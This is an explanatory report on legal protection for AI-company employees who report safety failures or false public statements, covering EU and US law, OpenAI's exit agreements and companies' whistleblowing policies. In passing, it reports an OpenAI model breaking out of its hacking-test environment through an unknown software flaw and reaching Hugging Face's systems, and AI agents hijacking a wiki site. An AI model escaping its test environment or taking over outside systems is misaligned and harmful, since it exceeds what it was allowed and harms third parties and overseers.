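# Whistleblower protection for AI employees who report misconduct or false public statements

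## What does it mean to protect a whistleblower?

A whistleblower is a person who reports or discloses wrongdoing, or a threat to the public interest, that they learned about through work. Examples include an accountant who tells the police about invented invoices, and an engineer at an AI developer (a company that builds AI models or systems) who tells a regulator that a model is more dangerous than the company has publicly said. Whistleblower protection is the body of law that forbids employers from punishing whistleblowers for what they reported.

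The definition covers only insiders who raise matters of public concern. A customer who complains about a chatbot may be right but is not a whistleblower, because the company cannot sack a customer. An engineer who complains that her bonus was too small has an ordinary employment dispute. The Council of Europe's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2014, hereafter the 2014 Recommendation), a set of principles for national laws, has the same two limits. It defines a whistleblower as anyone who, through a work-based relationship, reports or discloses a threat or harm to the public interest.

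Whistleblowers can report internally to their employer (a manager, a compliance officer or the board), externally to an authority such as a regulator or the police, or publicly to the press or directly to the public. Citing research, the Council of Europe wrote that the vast majority go to their employer first, whatever their country's law provides. According to its leaflet *Protecting Whistleblowers*, in many cases the employer did not know of the problem and quickly corrects it. Problems arise when the employer already knew or does not want to know.

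Retaliation is any harm that a worker suffers because of a report. Dismissal is the most obvious form. *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the European Union's main law on whistleblower protection, lists fifteen forms, many of them easy to pass off as routine management: a withheld promotion, a poor performance review, a transfer, a bad reference. It also lists blacklisting across an industry, which matters in AI because a handful of firms do the most advanced work. An employer can also sue the worker, or cancel company shares that were part of her pay. Threats count under the directive too, since they can silence both the worker and colleagues who hear of them.

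### The parts of a whistleblower law

Each whistleblower law protects only certain reports by certain workers. Lawyers call a report that meets a law's conditions a protected disclosure, and retaliating against a worker for making one is illegal. A worker whose report fails any of the conditions can rely only on ordinary employment law.

Material scope is the range of subjects on which a law protects a report. Norway's was very broad. According to the Council of Europe's *Protection of Whistleblowers* (2015), a guide for governments, Norwegian employees could report any "censurable" activity, whether or not it broke the law. The United Kingdom's act, as it then stood, listed the subjects it covered: crimes, breaches of a legal obligation, miscarriages of justice, dangers to health or safety, damage to the environment, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. Under the European Union's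 directive, a report must concern an act that breaks EU law in one of the fields the directive covers, or that defeats the purpose of the EU rules in that field. Scope matters most when conduct is dangerous or dishonest but breaks no rule, which is common with a new technology.

Personal scope is the set of people whom a law protects. A narrow law covers only employees. The European Union's directive also covers the self-employed, shareholders, trainees, people who work for contractors and suppliers, former staff and job applicants. It also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the whistleblower's report. The argument for a broad law is that a person's access to the facts depends on her work rather than her type of contract.

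A law must also specify who can receive a protected report. Under the directive, a worker may report to her employer first or go directly to an authority, but public disclosure is protected only in certain circumstances, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. A worker who goes to the press outside these circumstances can lose protection even if her report is true.

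A worker can keep protection even if her report was wrong. Most people inside an organisation know only part of what happens there, and an investigation may later find an innocent explanation. The usual standard is therefore reasonable belief, meaning that the worker had good grounds at the time to think the information was true. Someone who knowingly reports a falsehood gets no protection. An engineer who dislikes her manager can still be right about the model, and the Council of Europe worded its principle so that motive would be irrelevant.

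Protection also depends on the burden of proof, the rule on who must prove why the worker was punished. The Whistleblowing International Network argued in *Burdens of Proof* (2018) that nothing has a greater effect on whether a whistleblower gets a fair chance. An employer that wants to get rid of someone can usually give a reason, such as a reorganisation or a missed deadline, and it holds the emails that would show whether the reason is real. Many laws therefore require the worker to prove part of the case and the employer to then prove that it acted on other grounds.

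*Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), a US Supreme Court ruling available on Justia, shows how much the worker's share of the burden of proof can matter. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant his reports to clients. The bank fired him soon afterwards, despite a recent strong performance review. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which forbids publicly traded companies to retaliate against employees who report securities fraud. Under the act, the worker must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the worker anyway.

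A jury awarded Murray $903,300. An appeals court threw out the verdict because Murray had not been required to prove that the bank meant to retaliate, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit then threw out the verdict again in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision, and the appeals judges held that the report must actually have helped to cause the dismissal. They did not find that UBS had a good reason for firing Murray. According to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again on 24 November 2025, nearly fourteen years after the dismissal.

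A worker in the same position would have less to prove under the European Union's directive. Once he shows that he made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove "duly justified grounds" for its action. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Burden of proof for whistleblower claims must be fully reversed* calls the wording conflicting and points to an introductory paragraph of the directive that requires the employer to show its action had no link to the report. An employer that had a justified ground but acted for a different reason might satisfy the first wording but not the second.

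Remedies for a worker who wins can include compensation for lost pay, damages for distress, and her job back. Long waits like Murray's fourteen years may be why the Council of Europe's drafters singled out interim relief, a temporary order that can, for example, suspend a dismissal while the case runs. The drafters also noted that returning to the same workplace may do the whistleblower more harm than good.

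### Protection, confidentiality, immunity and reward

Protection from retaliation is only one of the things a law can offer, and a worker may have it while lacking the others.

Confidentiality means that the recipient of a report knows who made it but does not pass on the name without consent, unless the law requires it. Anonymity goes further because nobody knows who made the report. Both work by keeping the employer from learning whom to punish, but both are weak in a small team. If only four people saw a test result, the employer has only four people to suspect when someone reports it. The European Union's directive partly addresses this by extending the duty of confidentiality to any information from which others could deduce the reporter's identity.

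Immunity protects a whistleblower from liability for the disclosure itself. Without it, a law might forbid a company to dismiss a worker but still let it sue her for revealing a trade secret. For someone who has signed a non-disclosure agreement (a contract not to reveal the company's confidential information), a lawsuit could be worse than dismissal. The European Union's directive protects workers from claims that include defamation, breach of secrecy and disclosure of trade secrets, if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Workers remain liable for any separate crime they committed to get the information, such as breaking into a computer system.

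A financial reward differs from protection against retaliation because it can go to someone who never suffered any. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some American statutes give the whistleblower only a right to sue over retaliation, while others add a payment. The best-known reward scheme is run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It pays 10 to 30 per cent of the fines to which a tip contributed, and it reported awards of $600 million for 2023, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Some people may need protection but not a reward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) gives the example of auditors, who may already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing. Auditors still need protection because their employers can dismiss them.

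### Whom each kind of law binds

Two European organisations have set standards on whistleblowing, and people often confuse them. The Council of Europe has 46 member states, and its European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg issues judgments that bind the states in each case. The European Union has 27 member states, all of which also belong to the Council of Europe, and a separate court, the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The United Kingdom belongs only to the Council of Europe, and the United States belongs to neither.

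The Council of Europe works mainly through treaties and recommendations. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and most of the organisation's treaties are open to non-member states, according to the Council of Europe's *About Treaties*. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention) is a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. Most of the treaties come with an explanatory report, written by experts, that may help governments apply the text but is not an authoritative interpretation of it. Recommendations to governments are not binding, but they carry what the Council of Europe calls "strong persuasive value", and its Committee of Ministers may ask governments what they have done about them.

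An EU directive binds member states. Under the treaty on which the EU bases its lawmaking, each state must achieve the result the directive sets but may choose how, normally by passing a national law (European Union, 2012). An EU regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state without needing a national law to implement it. A statute is a law that a national or state legislature passes, and it can bind companies and individuals directly, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bound UBS.

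The 2014 Recommendation applies only to governments, so a company cannot break it by dismissing a whistleblower. A worker's protection usually depends on whether a legislature or court has turned its principles into rules that bind her employer.

### The evaluator's case

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator works for an AI developer whose shares are not publicly traded. Her job is to test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a user build a biological weapon. One model fails a test by giving the kind of help the test is meant to detect. The company then publishes a safety report stating that the model passed. No law required the company to run the test. She tells her manager, who ignores her. She considers going to an authority and then to the press, but the company dismisses her before she does either.

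*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's safety policy and credits the company with an established whistleblower mechanism.

Under that policy, Microsoft tracks whether its models could assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, or advanced autonomous action. The company commits to publishing information about relevant evaluations. It also offers staff an internal channel where they can report anonymously, and promises to protect them from retaliation. Microsoft made these commitments itself, and the invented developer could have made the same ones.

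The evaluator may have difficulty getting legal protection for several reasons. The test was voluntary, so she may struggle to name a rule that the company broke by releasing the model, though its false statement about the result may have broken one. She has spoken only to her manager, so a law that protects only reports to an authority would not cover what she has done so far. Her employer is also a private company, and legislators wrote some of the older statutes for publicly traded firms.

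In one variation she does the same work for a contractor that the developer hires to run the test. The model fails, and the developer publishes the same false report. She tells her manager, who ignores her, and the contractor dismisses her. The developer that misled the public never employed her, but it can still put pressure on her by threatening to cancel the contract. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended both whistleblower protections and safe harbours for third-party evaluators, meaning rules that shield outside testers from legal action, and she might need both.

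## Why has protection been proposed for AI employees?

The case for protecting AI employees rests on four claims. Employees see test results, security lapses and release decisions that outsiders do not. Often, only someone with that access can tell whether a company's public statement about safety is true. Regulators depend largely on what companies tell them. Many of the harms employees fear would not involve breaking the law, so a statute that protects only reports of illegal conduct would not cover warnings about them.

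### What employees can see

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of the environment where the company was testing its hacking ability. It exploited a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a software company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Months earlier, two employees had reportedly warned OpenAI's executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats repeated these allegations in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October, citing the New York Times (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). If they are true, people inside the company knew about the weakness long before Hugging Face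 had any reason to know about it.

Outsiders sometimes find problems without help from employees. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), the public learned from independent researchers that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hijacked a German wiki site. The company had reportedly known about this for months. Once a company releases a model, anyone with access can test it, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that large numbers of outside testers can find problems that a company's own staff overlook. Employees have the greatest advantage over outsiders before release, and in knowing what executives had been told when they made a decision.

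Outsiders also struggle to check what a company says about its own conduct. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the US lawmakers Warren and Trahan described a 2022 test in India of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The test used a new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine and went ahead before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied that the test had happened, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. A user in India might have noticed the search engine behaving oddly, but could hardly have known whether the safety board had approved the model.

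The evaluator in the hypothetical case has the same kind of knowledge. Outsiders might repeat her test on the released model and see the model fail, but the company could reply that it had tested a different version. Only the company's internal records, or someone who had seen them, could show that it knew about the failure when it published its safety report.

Officials can ask for such records, but a company may answer only part of the request. In an August 2026 letter about the Hugging Face breach, dozens of members of Congress asked OpenAI for the relevant logs and said the company had failed to detect the breach for several days (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied but did not release the logs, according to a September statement from Casar's office. The lawmakers later complained that the reply also did not mention the two employees' warnings.

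Agencies with legal powers can get more information. Nolan reports that California's attorney general issued a subpoena to OpenAI in an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, and a subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents. But investigators need to know which documents to ask for, and an employee can tell them.

### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, set out much of this argument in an open letter on 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven gave their names, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement (a contract not to criticise the company) when he left OpenAI. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed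 the letter.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak duties to share what they know with governments. Until government oversight is effective, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed employees to raise concerns only with the companies themselves, which might be failing to address them. The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower protections insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks "are not yet regulated".

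They asked companies for four commitments. The first was not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by blocking financial benefits they have already earned. The second was to provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, with regulators and with an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The third was to allow current and former staff to raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets. The fourth was not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

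The signatories qualified that last request by accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they argued, staff should remain free to go to the public. The European Union's limits on public disclosure follow a similar logic.

All four of the letter's requests went to companies rather than legislators, but its reasoning supports a law more strongly than it supports voluntary commitments. If financial incentives make companies unreliable judges of what to disclose, those incentives also make a company's promise not to retaliate less reliable.

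AI employees have some freedom to speak about risk. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). People can sign a general appeal without revealing anything confidential, but an employee who says that a particular model failed a particular test takes a much greater personal risk and gives a regulator much more useful information.

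### Dangers that break no law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for expert advice on AI policy in September 2024. Bommasani and colleagues wrote the resulting report, which came out in June 2025. They cited the Right to Warn letter and agreed that existing protections often focus on violations of the law. For example, they wrote, a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy could clearly create a risk without breaking any law. They suggested that policymakers consider covering a broader range of conduct, perhaps by borrowing the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity.

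The report also discussed whether protection should extend to contractors, which would improve accountability but cost more. It noted that public employees generally have stronger protection than private ones, although private companies build most of the leading models. The report did not support or oppose any bill. It deliberately left out enforcement and the effect of non-disclosure agreements, while calling both essential to the design of a whistleblower law. It is therefore more useful as evidence of a gap in protection than as guidance on how to fill it.

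A lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may show how employees try to work around the gap in whistleblower protection. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026. He alleges that his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, rejected his proposals for safety measures on the chatbot Grok and fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to company leaders. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

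In the suit, Kim said he had complained that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Presenting a safety concern as a prediction of law-breaking may help him under a law that centres on illegality, but an engineer who simply thought a model was dangerous would have to make a similar argument.

The gap has narrowed since 2024 because legislators have passed laws on AI safety. But Sayidali and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only above a "catastrophic" threshold, which they give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Disclosures about serious dangers below that threshold would not be covered.

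### Dismissals with disputed motives

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. She had opposed the company's planned "adult mode", which would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She told the Wall Street Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false". The company has said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she raised.

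Motive is hard to prove in a case like this. An employer may have a genuine complaint about someone and also be glad to lose a critic, so both accounts could be partly true. The timing is weak evidence because Beiermeister's job was to assess products, and almost any dismissal from that post would come soon after an objection. The company also holds most of the evidence, and it may have good reason to keep another employee's complaint confidential.

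The outcome could then depend on whether the law presumes retaliation or requires her to prove it. Even if she proved the motive, she might lose, because an adult mode may be lawful and her objections to it might not count as a protected disclosure.

A second dispute at OpenAI became public in October 2026. The company had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, which OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently.

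Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. Balesni said the company complained that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

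OpenAI rejects their version. It told NPR that all three had broken its policies on sensitive information more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. An unnamed research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company shared, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, another safety group. Disappearing messages leave little evidence of what anyone said. They may suggest that someone had something to hide, but many people use them routinely.

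The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three employees had shared, with whom, and why that was a reason to fire them. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI fired them for handling secrets carelessly or for having unwelcome contact with its critics. The Democrats also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

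It is also unclear whether the three legally count as whistleblowers. They deny giving confidential information to outsiders, and Korbak says he was only doing his job. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, as writing that California law protects reports to the government, law enforcement or the employer, but not to private third parties or the press. The Right to Warn signatories had wanted staff to be able to take concerns to an independent expert organisation. METR seems to fit that description, but on Bullock's reading the law does not protect staff who take concerns to such an organisation.

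OpenAI's earlier dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner led to a similar dispute. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reports his claim that the outside discussions OpenAI objected to were normal at the company. These disputes and Kim's suit involve allegations and denials rather than findings of retaliation. In the case of the India test, however, Microsoft withdrew its denial.

Even unproved allegations of retaliation can affect the employees who remain, because someone who thinks her company might retaliate may decide not to report a failed test. In their joint letter, the three researchers told OpenAI's safety leaders that abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. The researchers have an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the effect.

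### Objections to special protection

Employers have a strong argument for secrecy, because AI companies hold very valuable trade secrets and some of their safety information is itself dangerous. For example, a full record of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build one. According to Nolan, Bloomberg reported that some of the information at issue in the October dispute concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

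The usual reply to concerns about secrecy is to limit who can receive a protected report and how much it may reveal. An evaluator could tell an authority that a model had failed a test without handing over the model's answers. Bommasani and colleagues think companies can give governments sensitive commercial information at little risk, provided the government keeps it secure. That condition would be hard to meet, because the agency would become an obvious target for spies. Disclosure to private groups is harder to defend, and Bullock, who works on AI law, thinks the law probably should not protect it. The need for secrecy is a good reason to restrict public disclosure, but not to let a company punish someone for telling a regulator.

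Another worry is that employees will raise vague or mistaken alarms. The Right to Warn letter described broad dangers, including human extinction, but no particular incident. Platformer responded with an article titled *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories' complaint that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more partly answers that question. A law can also require detail. Sayidali and colleagues favour protecting reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. US law has used similar wording for federal employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues write that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak.

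That test would exclude a general complaint that a company is reckless, but it would probably cover the evaluator's report of a failed weapons test. Mistaken reports are harder to exclude. Experts disagree about how likely the worst harms are, so two competent researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same result, and a reasonable belief standard might protect both. An honest mistake does less harm when the report goes to an authority that can investigate quietly than when it goes to a newspaper.

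Employers also fear that employees will present ordinary disagreements as misconduct. Staff at AI companies often argue about when to release a model and how much testing is enough. Someone who loses such an argument, or expects to lose her job for other reasons, might file a report to make herself harder to dismiss. Beiermeister's objection to adult mode could be read as a warning about children's safety or as one side of a product debate.

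One way to separate policy disagreements from reports of misconduct is to compare the company's conduct with its public statements. An employee who would have preferred another month of testing has a policy disagreement. If the company publicly promised that month and skipped it, she is reporting a broken commitment, and if it then claimed to have done the testing, she is reporting a false statement, as the evaluator was. The drawback is that companies might respond by making vaguer promises. An employer could also still dismiss a protected employee for a genuine, unrelated reason.

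Cost is a more practical objection. Employers must set up reporting channels, investigate reports and defend lawsuits, some of them unfounded. Bommasani and colleagues warn that covering contractors and other third parties may require further channels and legal arrangements. A company afraid of leaks might also show test results to fewer employees, which could make its safety work worse. Large developers can afford to comply, and some already run internal channels. The burden is heavier for a small start-up, but legislators could exempt it from running a formal channel while still forbidding retaliation.

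The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, which makes it hard to argue, as some do, that general employment law is enough there. According to Sayidali and colleagues, private-sector workers are protected when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most warnings about AI safety fall outside those categories. They add that most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegal conduct.

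The objection has more force in countries with broad whistleblower laws. Norway's "censurable" standard and the United Kingdom's protection for reports of health and safety dangers did not need to mention AI. A general law of that kind could protect both AI engineers and chemical engineers, without being rewritten for each new technology. Congress has usually worked industry by industry, passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the collapse of the energy company Enron and further protections after the 2008 financial crisis. Under that approach, AI employees without a law of their own must rely on statutes written for other industries.

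## What do AI companies' contracts and policies allow employees to say?

What an AI company's employees can say depends partly on their contracts and the company's whistleblowing policy. The contracts limit what employees may reveal, and the company can enforce those limits. In its policy, the company promises not to punish employees for raising concerns, but they may have no way to enforce that promise.

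### How a contract silences without a lawsuit

Companies have good reasons to use non-disclosure agreements, but a potential whistleblower who has signed one has to decide for herself what counts as confidential, and she faces the consequences if she is wrong. A non-disparagement agreement goes further because it also covers criticism that reveals no confidential information. For example, a former evaluator who had signed one could not safely write that her old employer's safety report was misleading, even if she relied only on public information.

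A company ordinarily has to sue to enforce either agreement, which is slow, expensive and public. But AI companies often pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar units that vest (become the employee's own) over several years. If the contract lets the company cancel vested equity, it can penalize a critic without going to court, and the critic must then sue to get the equity back.

The company can also let her keep her equity but stop her from selling it. Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, so staff can usually sell only when the company organises or approves a sale.

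These threats can work even if the company never carries them out, and they work better if the agreement also bars people who sign it from mentioning it. Job applicants then cannot find out about the terms, departing staff cannot easily compare them, and outsiders may mistake a former employee's silence for satisfaction.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

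Daniel Kokotajlo, who later signed the Right to Warn letter, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI, according to Sayidali and colleagues. To stay free to criticise the company, he had to be willing to lose the money.

A day after the report, Sam Altman confirmed that the contract existed, according to Nordot. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He called the provision a mistake and said he hadn't known about it but should have.

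Vox then published leaked documents that made it harder to believe that Altman hadn't known. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* treated them as a sign that he had. Business Insider reported that he signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity. Piper found the relevant powers in those papers. Altman's signature shows that he approved the papers, but he may not have read every clause.

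The letters to departing staff are harder to explain as an oversight. One said that people with vested units had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", according to the excerpt that mhlakhani (2024) posted. Two senior executives, Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, signed that letter, and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, signed the non-disclosure agreement. The agreement offered the employee nothing in return except equity she had already earned. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

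These documents don't contradict Altman's statement that OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity. But a departing employee with 60 days to decide could not have known whether OpenAI would cancel theirs.

According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, OpenAI within weeks removed the non-disparagement terms from future contracts and released former staff from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Anthropic also dropped non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

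OpenAI (2026) wrote in a post about its whistleblowing policy that current and former staff are still bound by confidentiality terms and may not reveal trade secrets, subject to their right to make protected disclosures. This restriction is much narrower than a lifelong ban on criticism, but its effect depends on which disclosures the law protects.

### The complaint to the SEC

One or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements. The SEC has a rule against impeding reports to it, and a letter of 1 July 2024 urged its chair, Gary Gensler, to act on the complaint. Senator Chuck Grassley's office shared the letter with reporters, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

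National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) lists four allegations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before they could give confidential information to federal authorities.
- Staff had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves contained securities violations.
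- Staff had to give up their right to whistleblower payments.

The consent requirement may be the most damaging of the four, because it makes an employee tell her employer that she wants to go to an authority. Grassley wrote to OpenAI to ask how many requests for consent it had received since 2023 and whether it had allowed the disclosures. He also asked for the records of each request and the number of SEC investigations OpenAI had faced.

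AIWI writes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took any direct action on the complaint. The SEC may have looked into the matter and closed it quietly, but it has made no public finding on whether the agreements were lawful. OpenAI had already changed its contracts by the time the letter became public, so press coverage seems to have achieved more than the complaint did. Grassley later introduced a federal bill that would bar employees from signing away their right to report.

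### What the companies' policies cover

OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced it on 12 January 2026 with a version that has separate procedures for misconduct and "AI Safety Concerns" (OpenAI, 2026). A safety concern can be any good-faith worry that the company's technology might cause harm, including a breach of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Staff do not need to show that anyone broke the law. The Right to Warn signatories' main complaint had been that whistleblower protections focused on illegal activity.

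However, OpenAI has a weaker process for safety concerns than for misconduct. When someone alleges misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. When someone raises a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. The team may refer the concern to senior leaders or a board committee, or conclude that it is about a business decision the company made properly. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The process may suit a disagreement about how much testing is enough, but it would not suit the evaluator's allegation that the company published a false result.

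In December 2025, Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy that covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety framework. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic handles other misconduct under a policy it has not published. Its transparency page also lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions.

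Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published their policies. Much of what outsiders know about these policies comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies by a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. The table combines the index's findings with information from the companies' own pages.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
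|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the policy public? | Yes | Partly: only for breaches of its safety framework | No, but Google's code of conduct is | No, but its code of conduct has a summary | No |
| Who may use it? | Staff, interns, contractors and others who provide services; former staff where EU law requires it | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners | Employees and the extended workforce | All Meta personnel | Employees; wider coverage unclear |
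| Main subjects | Breaches of law or company policy; AI safety | Breaches of the safety framework; a private policy covers law and other company rules | Breaches of law or company rules; AI safety | Breaches of law or company rules; AI safety | Mostly unpublished |
| Breaches of its own safety framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a dedicated procedure is still in development | No evidence |
| False public statements? | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No evidence |
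| Who investigates? | Compliance, HR, legal or security teams; compliance only reviews safety concerns | Responsible Scaling Officer receives framework reports | Not public | Planned AI procedure sends reports to the chief AI officer and others | Not public |
| Reports to authorities? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for imminent threats to public safety |

OpenAI's policy differs most from its closest rivals' on false public statements. The Future of Life Institute asked companies which of five kinds of concern their policies explicitly cover. OpenAI selected four and left out misleading communications to regulators, evaluators or the public. An employee could still try to report a false safety claim as fraud or as unlisted misconduct, since OpenAI also invites those reports, but she would have more reason to doubt that the policy protected her.

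OpenAI's policy allows employees to report to an authority without telling the company first, including to Congress, the SEC and the California attorney general's hotline. But OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct. The only exception is in an appendix for the European Union, and it follows the limits in the EU's whistleblower directive.

### How outsiders rate the policies

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute scored AI companies' whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of the items from international standards and the EU directive on whistleblowers, and added some specific to AI. Anthropic scored 5.7 overall, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. On reports of deception, including deception of the public, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each scored 10, OpenAI 2 and xAI 0.

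The differences among the top three companies' scores are too small to mean much. For instance, OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy describes a hotline that lets the company reply to people who report anonymously. The overall score is roughly the average of five category scores, so full marks on that item alone would have brought OpenAI level with Google DeepMind.

The scores also mix published text with companies' descriptions of documents that outsiders cannot read. OpenAI told the institute that its policy broadly protected disclosures to outsiders, which in the question included journalists, but added a note that the policy specifically protects reports to government agencies. Anyone can read the policy and see that the note is more accurate. Nobody outside Google can check Google DeepMind's score of 10 for protecting public disclosure against the company's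 policy. xAI's low score may be too low, because the institute gave 0 wherever it had no information.

AIWI evaluated only what OpenAI had published. It compared the 2024 policy with the EU directive and with principles from Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, and asked outside specialists to review the analysis. It then sent its findings to OpenAI, which replied that a revision was already under way. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI's preliminary assessment of the revised policy, found that it wholly or partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published.

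The improvements included a separate category for AI safety and a target of acknowledging misconduct reports within two business days. But AIWI found no way for a whistleblower to appeal the outcome, and nothing showing how independent the compliance team is from executives. Only the European appendix requires the company to get the whistleblower's consent before sharing their identity more widely.

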